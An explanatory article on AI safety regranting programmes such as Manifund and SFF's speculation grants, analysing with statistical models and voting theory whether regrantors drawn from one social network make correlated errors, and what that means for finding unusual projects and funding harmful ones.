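# Correlated Judgment Among AI Safety Regrantors Drawn from One Social Network

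## What AI safety regranting is and why its diversity is questioned

Regranting is a form of philanthropy in which a donor gives several people, called regrantors, their own budgets and lets each choose what to fund. In AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, regrantors are mostly researchers, founders and managers who make grants alongside their main jobs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the giving of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, of a second donor, calls them "speculators". Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in July 2026, calls them "direct grantors".

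Manifund, a platform that publishes every grant its regrantors make, credits the regranting model to the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* announced a first cohort of 21 regrantors, who would typically have between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. The fund's stated reason was that large funders "aren't always aware of the best opportunities". FTX went bankrupt that November, and Manifund started its own smaller programme in 2023.

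One reason donors fund regranting is to keep the field from depending on a single institution's judgment. Regranting can help with that only if regrantors judge differently from the institution and from one another, but most of them come from two closely linked communities.

### From budget to payment

Donors to Manifund, a registered US charity, either divide their money among named regrantors or let Manifund divide it. Most grants start with a conversation between a regrantor and a potential grantee, though applicants can also post proposals on the public site. A regrantor who decides to fund a project names an amount and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal, legitimate and within the charity's mission, then pay the grantee. Manifund can veto any grant but expects to defer to regrantors in most cases, and it scrutinizes grants more closely when the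 regrantor advises the project. Manifund wrote that by 2025 the money could reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

The staff check covers law and mission. Whether the project is any good is for one person to decide.

Organisations apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and any speculator may approve a grant from their own budget. They must notify the other speculators but don't need to persuade them. SFF explains in *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) that speculators never hold the money, and that their budgets are spreadsheet entries recording how far SFF plans to follow their suggestions. Some months later, a panel assesses the value of the same grants, and SFF raises or lowers each speculator's budget according to the result. Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have a reason to anticipate the panel's preferences, although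 they are free to ignore them.

Speculators also largely control which applications reach the main funding round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Only applicants with a speculation grant are sure of a place, and SFF reports that over 95% of the applications its panels evaluated in past rounds had one. One speculator's approval is enough, but having forty speculators helps an unusual applicant only if at least one of them sees the project differently from the rest.

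Lightcone Commons offers funders a similar tool. According to Oliver Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026), a funder can give chosen people a budget for grants they can make immediately and on their own. If the next funding round allocates money to the same project, the first dollars refill the grantor's budget.

Foundation staff choose grants differently from regrantors. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and until recently called Open Philanthropy, employs specialists who mostly find grants through their own research. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes staff who recruit founders, design funding programmes, advise grantees and write the memos that shape the foundation's strategy. They do this full time and follow the institution's strategy.

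Evaluator panels are another model, in which several people rank or score the same pool of applications and a rule or a donor turns their views into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used twelve such evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, in 2026, and a round takes six to eight months. At the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small AI safety grants, managers scored proposals and the fund supported those whose average cleared a bar, according to a commenter on Manifund's launch post who had served there. A regrantor can fund a project that only they favor, while a panel member's favorite also depends on the other members' scores. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* makes the same distinction, noting that speculators chose these grants "on an individual agent basis, instead of a committee".

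### The size of the programmes

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest last updated on 1 November 2026, compares the main funders and warns that many of its figures are best guesses. The table draws on the digest and the programmes' own accounts.

| Programme | Who decides | People and budgets | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | 13 regrantors in 2025, $100,000 or more each | $2m in 2025 |
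| SFF Speculation Grants | One speculator | About 40 speculators, roughly $400,000–500,000 each | About $20m in combined budgets |
| Lightcone Commons direct grants | One direct grantor | Launch post gives no figures | "Limited" in the first round; the whole round expects about $45m |
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation staff | About 75 full-time equivalents on AI safety | $409m in 2025; about $1bn expected in 2026 |

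Manifund as a whole moved about $6m in 2025 and $7.05m in the first ten months of 2026, but much of that came from donors who use the site but are not regrantors. Manifund was still raising money for 2026, and hoped for at least $2m, or $5m to run a larger programme with about 35 regrantors.

In 2025, Manifund's regrantors gave about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety, and the speculators' combined budgets came to about 5% of it. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a single grant of $160m to Resolution, an AI safety organisation, which is about thirty times everything Manifund's regrantors have given since 2023. Regranting is too small to matter much by volume, so it has to find projects that the large funders would miss or refuse. Manifund accepts this, and in its 2025 announcement it told regrantors that its donors did not want their money merely to replace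 Open Philanthropy's.

### The advocates' case

The most obvious advantage of regranting is speed. A researcher who needs computing time or a plane ticket this month cannot wait half a year for a panel, but a regrantor with a budget can promise the money during the first conversation. Manifund adds that people who decide alone and are accountable for the result will make more speculative grants than a committee would.

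The argument from local knowledge is that everyone's view, including a professional's, is limited by their contacts and expertise, so dozens of part-time grantmakers in different parts of the field should notice things that a central office cannot. Manifund frames this as a bet that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do better than a professional's last $100,000.

Manifund's favourite example is Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop during training. In 2023, four regrantors gave the group its first funding, a total of $143,200. The main contributor, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, had mentored the group's founder, Jesse Hoogland, in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?* calls this the "sweet spot for regranting", because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that an application form would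 not have included. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160m. Manifund calculates that if the early grants had been an investment, they would now be worth $7.6m, more than the $5.2m budget of its regranting programme to date.

The last part of the case for regranting is about who holds power over the field. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a list of people it hoped to recruit for 2026, says that less centralised funding decisions "promote an intellectually diverse ecosystem" and that contrarian views should not disqualify anyone. Manifund also makes a related but separate claim, that regranting is "a decentralizing force" because it seeds new organisations instead of concentrating talent in AI companies and large charities. That could be true even if every regrantor thought alike, since twenty new organisations can all follow the same idea.

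Most of this comes from fundraising posts, and Manifund chose the success stories. Manifund often argues that an early grant was good by pointing out that Coefficient Giving, SFF or another established funder later gave more. If those funders share the regrantors' assumptions, their later grants are weak confirmation. They may also have followed the regrantors' lead. Manifund thinks that public comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise money from SFF.

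### The two communities

The rationalist community formed in the late 2000s around LessWrong, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote about how people can reason better and why advanced AI might be dangerous. Effective altruism began around the same time, largely in Oxford, among people who wanted to use evidence and argument to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them first gave to global health, but a large part of the movement later turned to risks that could end or cripple civilisation, especially AI, a concern it shared with the rationalists.

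Neither community has a membership roll, and many people belong to both. They read the same forums, go to the same conferences, and in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices and houses. Funding also runs through the same circles. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96m for the organisation behind LessWrong, as part of its work on "growing and empowering the community" concerned with global catastrophic risks (*Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*, 2023). The same organisation now runs Lightcone Commons. Five of the eighteen speculators whom SFF listed by name in 2025 are also among the fifteen evaluators listed for Lightcone Commons in Manifund's bulletin.

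### The objection

A commenter in a *Criticism Thread* about Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that grantmakers and grantees in Berkeley share one social scene, to the point where many of the foundation's staff could hardly date anyone there without a conflict of interest. Regrantors might help, since a donor can pick people who live elsewhere or have other friends, but the commenter suspected that by default they would be the same people.

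That is one person's suspicion, but the way programmes recruit gives it some support. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the speculators from people they trust. Manifund chose its first regrantors partly because they shared its values, and several of those it announced in 2025 had earlier received grants through the platform. Its list for 2026 has a category for people whose networks reach into other fields, countries or age groups. The only person in it is a college student on leave to work at an AI safety organisation, and Manifund concedes that the list "could use more of this". Regrantors spend without supervision, so a donor can hardly avoid choosing people they trust, and these tend to be people they already know.

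Having friends in common is harmful when it leads regrantors to make the same mistakes. If a regrantor overrates a research group because she misread its paper, another regrantor is unlikely to misread it in the same way, and across many people such errors tend to cancel. But if she overrates the group because a respected mentor vouched for it, or because everyone she reads believes that its line of research is the one that matters, other regrantors who ask the same mentor and read the same essays will err in the same direction. Adding more regrantors with the same sources will repeat this shared error. It is usually measured by error correlation, which runs from 0 when two people's mistakes are unrelated to 1 when they are identical, at which point forty regrantors judge no better than one.

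Shared errors can also lead regrantors to overlook the same good projects. Much of their dealflow, the funding opportunities that reach them, comes through personal contacts. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* complains that the people its author asked for leads were not in the habit of looking for new ones. One candidate's name came from someone who had already made a regrant to him. A good project outside everyone's contacts gets no grant and no write-up, so there is no record of the mistake to examine.

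Much of the advocates' case holds despite the objection. Forty people who agree about everything can still pay a grantee within a week. Regrantors also differ in their local knowledge; Hubinger, for example, knew Hoogland's work as a mentor, and others did not. The dispute is over how much of a regrantor's judgment rests on such first-hand knowledge of particular people. A larger group adds a lot if most of it does, but much less if the judgment rests on common beliefs about which research will matter, because knowing the applicant well doesn't correct those beliefs.

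### Agreement, error and co-funding

People debating regranting often don't distinguish between regrantors agreeing because the evidence is good, agreeing because they share an error, and giving to the same project.

Good evidence should produce agreement. Two competent doctors who look at a clear X-ray will give the same diagnosis because both see the fracture, whether or not they trained at the same hospital. Error correlation concerns only the part of each judgment that is wrong, so regrantors can agree almost all the time and still make unrelated errors. To distinguish such agreement from a shared mistake, an observer needs to know how the projects turned out, or at least what each regrantor relied on.

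Co-funding, where two or more regrantors pay for one project, is far easier to see. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public record of the programme's grants, lists five regrantors who gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which researches the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had invited Forethought to apply and gave $200,000. Ethan Perez of Anthropic gave $100,000 and wrote that Forethought's work had shaped his own research. Their reasons are partly separate, and all five regrantors may be right, but they may also all have been impressed by the same essays, and the grant total would be the same in either case.

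Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says that Kidd and Rachel Weinberg, another regrantor, added money to Timaeus because Hubinger had funded and endorsed it. The post presents this as a benefit of being in a community of grantmakers, and following Hubinger looks sensible given how Timaeus fared. But anyone who treated each contribution as an independent judgment of the project would have counted Hubinger's opinion more than once.

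Regrantors who fund different projects do not necessarily think independently. A regrantor may agree fully with a colleague's case for a project but spend the money elsewhere because the colleague has already funded it. Two regrantors who share a mistaken view of which research matters can fund different groups for years without ever appearing on the same grant. Regrantors may also fund the same project for quite different reasons, since a project too large for one budget may need several backers.

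## What happens when judges who share errors are averaged

Suppose thirteen regrantors each estimate how much good a project would do, and a donor takes the average. Real regrantors mostly spend alone, but averaging is the simplest way to combine judgments, and the effect of a shared error is easiest to see there. Each estimate has three parts:

estimate = truth + shared error + individual error

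The truth is the project's actual value. On any one project, the shared error is the same for all thirteen judges, while the individual error differs from person to person. Both errors vary from project to project, sometimes making an estimate too high and sometimes too low.

### The variance of an average

The variance of such errors measures their typical size, and is the average squared error when the errors centre on zero. Its square root, the standard deviation (SD), is in the same units as the estimates. We assume for now that all regrantors are equally accurate, so each one's total error has the same variance, σ². The error correlation ρ is then the fraction of σ² that comes from the shared error. If ρ is 0.3, the shared error accounts for 30% of the variance and individual error for the other 70%.

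Averaging does nothing to the shared error, because the average of thirteen copies of a number is that number. It contributes ρσ² to the variance of the average, however many people take part. Individual errors partly cancel. The sum of n unrelated errors has n times the variance of one, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so they contribute (1−ρ)σ²/n. Together:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

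For thirteen regrantors with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the shared error contributes 0.30 to the variance of their average judgment, and their individual errors contribute 0.05. Recruiting more regrantors can reduce only the 0.05.

### The effective number of judges

A more intuitive way to put the same result is to ask how many fully independent judges would do as well as the actual group. The average of k independent judges has variance σ²/k. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for k gives the effective number of judges:

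effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As the group grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. The table gives its value for the thirteen regrantors Manifund had in 2025, for the 35 it would like in a larger programme, and for a group of unlimited size.

| Error correlation ρ | 13 regrantors | 35 regrantors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 35 | No ceiling |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 10 |
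| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.3, increasing the number of regrantors from 13 to 35 raises the effective number from 2.8 to 3.1. These values of ρ are illustrative, since no published study appears to have measured the error correlation among regrantors. It could be 0.05 or 0.6. But unless ρ is close to zero, adding regrantors soon makes little difference, and a programme that wants more independent judgment may do better to lower ρ than to recruit. If the correlation among 13 regrantors falls from 0.3 to 0.25, their effective number rises to 3.25, slightly more than that of 35 regrantors at 0.3. At 0.2 it is 3.8, which no number of regrantors at 0.3 could reach.

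Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the more general case of sources whose estimation errors move together, with special attention to errors that follow a multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. They found that dependent sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on this number "tend to be remarkably low". For someone making a decision, the value added by each additional dependent source can fall rapidly, and even an endless supply of such sources can be worth considerably less than knowing the truth. A later note in the same journal has the practical question as its title, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991).

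### What correlation leaves intact

Correlation reduces the gain from adding judges but doesn't make any of them less accurate. At ρ = 1 the average has variance σ², the same as a single judge, so thirteen identical opinions are exactly as good as one. That one opinion may be very good if it comes from somebody who knows the field well. A donor who would trust one such regrantor has reason to trust all thirteen just as much, but no more.

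Making regrantors more accurate can reduce the variance of their average more than adding regrantors does, because σ² multiplies every term in the formula. If each of thirteen regrantors makes errors 10% smaller and ρ stays at 0.5, the variance falls from 0.54 to 0.44. Adding more regrantors without improving their accuracy could not bring it below 0.50.

ρ stays the same only if the shared error shrinks in proportion to the individual errors, and reading applications more carefully may reduce only the individual ones. If the thirteen judges eliminated all their individual errors but kept the shared error, the variance of their average would fall only from 0.54 to 0.50, and ρ would rise to 1.

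The model assumes that errors are equally correlated for every pair of regrantors. In a real network some pairs are close friends and others have never met, but the formula still holds if all regrantors are equally accurate and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. A constant bias is more of a problem, because ρ measures only how errors vary together. If the whole community overrated every project by the same amount, ρ would be the same. Regrantors would still rank the projects in the same order, but the bias would affect whether they think the field deserves the money at all.

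### Disagreement and accuracy

The variance formula describes what happens on average over many projects. For a single question, there is an exact equation that holds for any set of answers. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, an article by the social scientist Scott Page on why organisations benefit from diversity, calls it the diversity prediction theorem:

collective error = average individual error − prediction diversity

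Collective error is the squared error of the group's average answer. Average individual error is the mean of the members' squared errors. Prediction diversity is the variance of their answers around the group's average.

Suppose a project's true value is 10 and three regrantors estimate it at 6, 12 and 15. They miss by 4, 2 and 5, so the average individual squared error is (16 + 4 + 25)/3 = 15. Their average estimate is 11, so the collective squared error is 1. The estimates lie 5, 1 and 4 away from 11, so the prediction diversity is (25 + 1 + 16)/3 = 14. The collective error equals the average individual error minus the diversity, or 15 − 14 = 1.

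If the regrantor who said 6 says 14 instead, she still misses by 4, but now all three regrantors overrate the project. The average individual error stays at 15, while prediction diversity drops to 1.6 and the collective error rises from 1 to 13.4.

Page applies the equation to seven published forecasts of the first dozen picks in the 2005 National Football League draft. The forecasters' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Subtracting the diversity of their predictions, 102.9, gives the crowd a squared error of 34.4, less than half that of the best forecaster. By the theorem, a crowd's squared error can never exceed the average of its members' squared errors, though Page notes that a crowd does not always beat its best member.

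Page concludes that diversity "matters just as much as individual ability". This is arithmetically correct, since one unit of diversity offsets one unit of individual error, but it is less useful as recruitment advice because a person who adds diversity can also add error. If the 12 in the three estimates of 14, 12 and 15 is replaced with 30, diversity rises from 1.6 to 53.6, but the collective error also rises, from 13.4 to 93.4. Disagreement helps when people err in opposite directions, but a newcomer who errs further in the same direction as everyone else makes the average worse.

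The theorem agrees with the variance formula. For thirteen regrantors with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the average individual error over many projects is 1 and the expected diversity is 0.46. Subtracting the second from the first gives the same 0.54. But a donor can calculate only the diversity from the estimates, because the other two terms depend on the projects' true values.

### When judges vote instead of estimating

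Funding decisions are often yes or no, and the classic result for groups voting on such choices is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is correct and that each voter, deciding independently, is more likely than not to choose it. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Thirteen independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 77% of the time, and thirty-five do so about 89% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of 100,000 voters who are each right only 51% of the time, where the chance of a wrong majority is about one in eight billion.

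The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann consider that conclusion absurd and blame the assumption of independence. They argue that independence fails even when voters don't influence one another, though influence is the usual complaint. They imagine a government in late 2007 asking a panel of economists, who are kept from communicating, whether a recession is coming. The economists still read the same public data, and if the data make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. Their votes could also be linked because they interpret the data with the same faulty theory, or even because the weather gives them all headaches.

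Regrantors who never discuss a project can be in the same position, and keeping their votes secret from one another would not change that.

Dietrich and Spiekermann hold these common causes fixed. Given the same evidence, theories and circumstances, the remaining differences between voters are independent. They call a problem easy if a voter facing it is more likely to be right than wrong, and difficult if the circumstances make the voter more likely to be wrong. The majority of a very large group will almost always be right on easy problems and wrong on difficult ones. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% difficult, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the group grows. It approaches 100%, as in Condorcet's theorem, only if there are no difficult problems.

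In their revised theorem, larger groups still do better than small ones, provided that voters tend, in a precise sense, to find problems easy more often than difficult. Without that condition, adding voters can do harm. In one of their examples, each voter is 99% likely to be right on half the problems, which are easy, and 49% likely to be right on the other half, which are slightly misleading. A single voter is right 74% of the time, but a huge electorate is right only 50% of the time, because its majority is almost certain to be wrong on the misleading problems. The loss would be small at the scale of a regranting programme, where thirteen voters would be right 73.5% of the time and forty-one about 72%. Still, majority voting, unlike averaging, can make a group do worse than its typical member.

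In a 1992 article on correlated votes, Krishna Ladha found that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between voters stays below a certain limit, according to a summary by Serguei Kaniovski of the Austrian Institute of Economic Research. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha also gave conditions under which a majority still beats the average voter, and showed that negative dependence between groups can improve the majority even when some voters are poorly informed. Strong positive correlation can keep the majority from ever approaching certainty of being right. In a funding programme, negative dependence would mean having regrantors from rival schools of thought, with each school tending to be right where the other is wrong.

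Majority votes have no simple equivalent of the effective number used for averages. When equally accurate people are averaged, their average correlation is all one needs to know about their dependence. But groups of voters with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* points out, because the votes can depend on one another in different patterns. *Bridging Dependence* (2026), which models voters influenced by an opinion leader, likewise finds that one value of ρ cannot describe the whole group, so there is no universal level of correlation below which the jury theorem is safe. The paper instead derives a cautious guarantee from the most strongly correlated pair, and the guarantee weakens as the leader's influence grows. Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can reduce its accuracy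 until it reaches a certain size, after which more jurors help again.

### Whether diversity beats skill

If similar judges add so little, a donor might prefer a varied group of less able people to a uniform group of the best. The best-known argument for this comes from a computer model. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Simple programs called agents searched for high values. Each agent had three step sizes, for example 1, 4 and 11. It tried each step in turn from its current point, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. Agents in a team took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped, until none of them could find a higher value.

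With step sizes of up to 12, teams of ten randomly chosen agents averaged 94.53, and teams of the ten best individual agents averaged 92.56. The gap was wider with steps of up to 20 (96.08 against 93.52) and narrower with teams of twenty (94.72 against 93.78). Hong and Page attribute the random teams' advantage to the best agents having similar rules, so they get stuck at the same points, whereas a random team usually includes an agent that can move on.

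However, the agents differed very little in skill. In the single run that the article describes in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. Choosing agents at random instead of taking the best lowered average individual skill by only 1.5 points. A pool in which everyone is almost equally good favours diversity about as much as any design could, and a donor choosing between an experienced AI researcher and a random applicant would face a much larger difference in skill.

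Hong and Page also offered a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a large enough random group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a still larger pool. They assume that no agent ever makes a solution worse, that no agent can always find the best one, that every solution short of the best can be improved by at least one agent, and that one agent is better than all the others. Page later called the result "a logical truth like the Pythagorean Theorem" and drew lessons for hiring from it.

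The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample uses three agents and four possible solutions, two of which have equal value. The agents can move between those two without improving anything, so all three do no better than the best agent alone. Ruling out equal values repairs the proof, but she argues that the assumptions then already guarantee that the full set of agents finds the best solution and that the best agent alone sometimes doesn't.

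The rest of the result depends on clones. Thompson illustrates this with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a team that includes all six agents. If the die is rolled 10,000 times and only the fifty best results are kept, the team is almost certainly fifty copies of the best agent. In the model, fifty copies do no better than one, so the mixed team does better. Employers cannot hire fifty copies of their best applicant, and fifty real people, even very similar ones, would also divide up the work.

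Thompson reran the simulation too, and got the same result as Hong and Page. But when she assembled the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's own measure, every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, was responsible for the original result.

Thompson's test undermines Hong and Page's measure of diversity more than the idea behind it. They compare rules position by position, so two agents with the steps 5, 6 and 9 in different orders can count as completely different. Thompson lists the ten best agents from one of her runs. Three of them use the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, and two others share 4, 12 and 13, so the best performers really were near-duplicates. It is still plausible that near-duplicates get stuck in the same places, but we can't use the model to work out how much skill is worth giving up to avoid them.

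Later work mostly supports the critics. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated Hong and Page's analysis and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that their models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does. Berger, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversität und Demokratie*, argue that the best-performing agents should not be interpreted as experts.

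The tasks also differ, because the agents take turns improving one solution while each regrantor estimates what a project is worth. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research as finding that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, but less when they solve difficult technical problems. Judging an AI safety project involves both kinds of task, because a regrantor may need to understand a technical proposal before estimating its value.

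### Thirteen insiders or four outsiders

For estimates, the variance formula can be used to calculate how much individual accuracy a donor can give up in exchange for independence. Suppose a donor can consult either thirteen insiders, each with an error SD of 1, or four outsiders whose errors are unrelated to one another. If the insiders' error correlation is 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.54. The outsiders' average has a variance of s²/4, where s is the SD of one outsider's error, so they do better only if s is below about 1.47. Four outsiders can therefore replace thirteen insiders even if their individual errors are typically almost 50% larger, but not if they are twice as large.

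The threshold depends heavily on the correlation among the insiders:

| ρ among 13 insiders | Variance of their average | Four outsiders do better if their error SD is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.47 |

If the correlation between the insiders' errors is only 0.1, the outsiders must be individually more accurate than the insiders for their average to be more accurate. Someone could accept every step of the argument for outsiders and still prefer the thirteen insiders because she thinks this correlation is low or that people outside the field make much larger mistakes about it.

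The outsiders' independence is also an assumption. Four economists from the same department would share errors of their own, so replacing one close-knit community with another may gain very little. A correlation of just 0.2 among their errors would lower the threshold from 1.47 to 1.16.

Adding an outsider is much safer than replacing the insiders. If the donor already has the thirteen insiders with ρ = 0.5 and adds one more equally weighted estimate, a fourteenth insider lowers the variance of the average only from 0.538 to 0.536. An independent outsider who is as accurate as the insiders lowers it to 0.469, and one whose errors are typically twice as large still lowers it to 0.485. Because her errors are independent of theirs, the outsider remains the better addition until her error SD reaches about 3.7 times that of an insider.

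## What happens when grantmakers decide alone or one after another

Because regrantors decide alone, a project that twelve of thirteen think worthless still goes ahead if the thirteenth funds it. Whether a project is funded depends on the most favourable judgment in the group, so the results for averages and votes don't directly apply.

### Whether anyone funds an unusual project

A good but unusual project might have only a 10% chance of being backed by each of thirteen regrantors. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all thirteen refuse is 0.9 to the power of 13, or about 25%, so the project has about a 75% chance of getting at least one backer.

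The beta-binomial model, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions that tend to coincide, shows how correlation changes this figure. Each unusual project has an appeal, the probability that any one regrantor would back it. Appeal averages 10% but varies: some projects appeal to almost no one in the network, and a few appeal to most people who see them. Given a project's appeal, the regrantors decide independently. The more appeal varies between projects, the more strongly any two regrantors' decisions are correlated, and ρ measures this correlation. At ρ = 0.3, about 43% of these projects have an appeal below 1%, so usually none of the thirteen regrantors will back such a project. The chance that an unusual project gets at least one backer falls to 39%.

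All the projects in this example are good, so every refusal is a mistake. This means ρ is still an error correlation, but now between yes-or-no decisions instead of numerical estimates. The chance that all n regrantors refuse is the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to n − 1, where a = 0.1(1/ρ − 1) and b = 0.9(1/ρ − 1).

| Correlation ρ | At least one of 13 says yes | At least one of 35 says yes |
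|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 35% |

Unlike the effective number of judges, coverage has no ceiling here, but it rises slowly with more regrantors. At ρ = 0.3, it would take roughly 600 regrantors to match the 75% coverage that thirteen independent ones achieve.

Each project gets 1.3 yeses on average whatever ρ is, but correlation concentrates them on fewer projects. A project with at least one willing backer has 1.7 on average if regrantors are independent, and 3.3 at ρ = 0.3. The extra backers help if the project is too expensive for one budget, but they do nothing for projects that have no backer.

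The 39% also depends on how the model assumes the correlation arises. Suppose that 30% of the time all thirteen regrantors take the same friend's advice, and that otherwise they decide independently. The correlation between any two of them is again 0.3, but the chance that at least one backs a given project is 55%. So to calculate coverage, a donor would need to know both ρ and whether regrantors occasionally copy one adviser or consistently overlook the same kinds of project.

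### The unilateralist's curse

The same calculation applies to a harmful project that each regrantor has a 10% chance of mistaking for a good one. A group of independent regrantors would fund it 75% of the time, and a correlated group 39% of the time. Correlation therefore makes the group miss more good projects but also fund fewer harmful ones.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem, which arises when several people who all want to serve the common good can each take the same action alone. Each estimates the action's value with some error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who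 imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

In the paper's model, people's errors in estimating an action's value are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and 89% with thirteen. Nobody in the model is selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but whether somebody acts depends only on the highest estimate, which tends to rise with the size of the group. If the thirteen people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that somebody acts falls from 89% to 70%.

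Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest of the three ways they suggest is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts, although people may still disagree afterwards, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous.

People can also correct their own estimates. A careful bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks the item is worth, because if she wins, she has probably overestimated it. Similarly, a regrantor can ask what a project is likely to be worth if she is the only person who likes it. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above 0. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes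 people for treating the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, including rational ones who could make this correction. The right correction depends on how correlated the estimates are as well as on how many people there are. If everyone's estimates are identical, nobody is unusually optimistic, and no correction is needed.

The last approach is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The group could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or have each member imagine how such a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, because height is unrelated to optimism.

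But a majority vote would defeat the purpose of regranting. If each of thirteen independent regrantors has a 10% chance of backing a good but unusual project, it would win a majority about once in 10,000 tries.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in arguing that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought the amount of it closer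 to what was right. If so, whether regrantors need a rule favouring conformity depends on how cautious they already are. They don't need another such rule if nobody in their network wants to fund something that respected colleagues dislike.

### Missed good projects against funded bad ones

The curse is most worrying when a project could harm people outside it, for example by publicising a dangerous technique. Many bad grants only waste money. If a regrantor spends $50,000 on useless research, that money could have gone elsewhere, but her colleagues' budgets are unaffected.

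Regrantors should also be less likely to approve a harmful project than a good one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of approving a good but unusual project and a 2% chance of approving a harmful one. With thirteen independent regrantors, 75% of the good projects and 23% of the harmful ones get funded, compared with 39% and 9% at ρ = 0.3. Independence adds about 35 good projects per hundred and 14 harmful ones per hundred. If the two kinds are equally common, independence does more good than harm unless a harmful project does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. In a field where a few projects could do enormous damage, independence could do more harm than good even though most grants are harmless.

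*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations where one approval is enough with those where every reviewer must approve. Suppose reviewers judge independently, and each approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Two reviewers then accept 91% of good projects and 51% of bad ones if one approval is enough, but 49% of good projects and 9% of bad ones if both must approve.

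If the projects on which the two reviewers disagree are worth funding on average, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, both reviewers should have to agree. With thirteen regrantors, the relevant projects are those with exactly one supporter, because a two-approval rule would drop them.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that combining the rules can accept more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer would. When four reviewers work in two pairs, and a project needs approval from both members of at least one pair, they accept 74% of good projects and 17% of bad ones. This result also requires the reviewers' errors to be independent.

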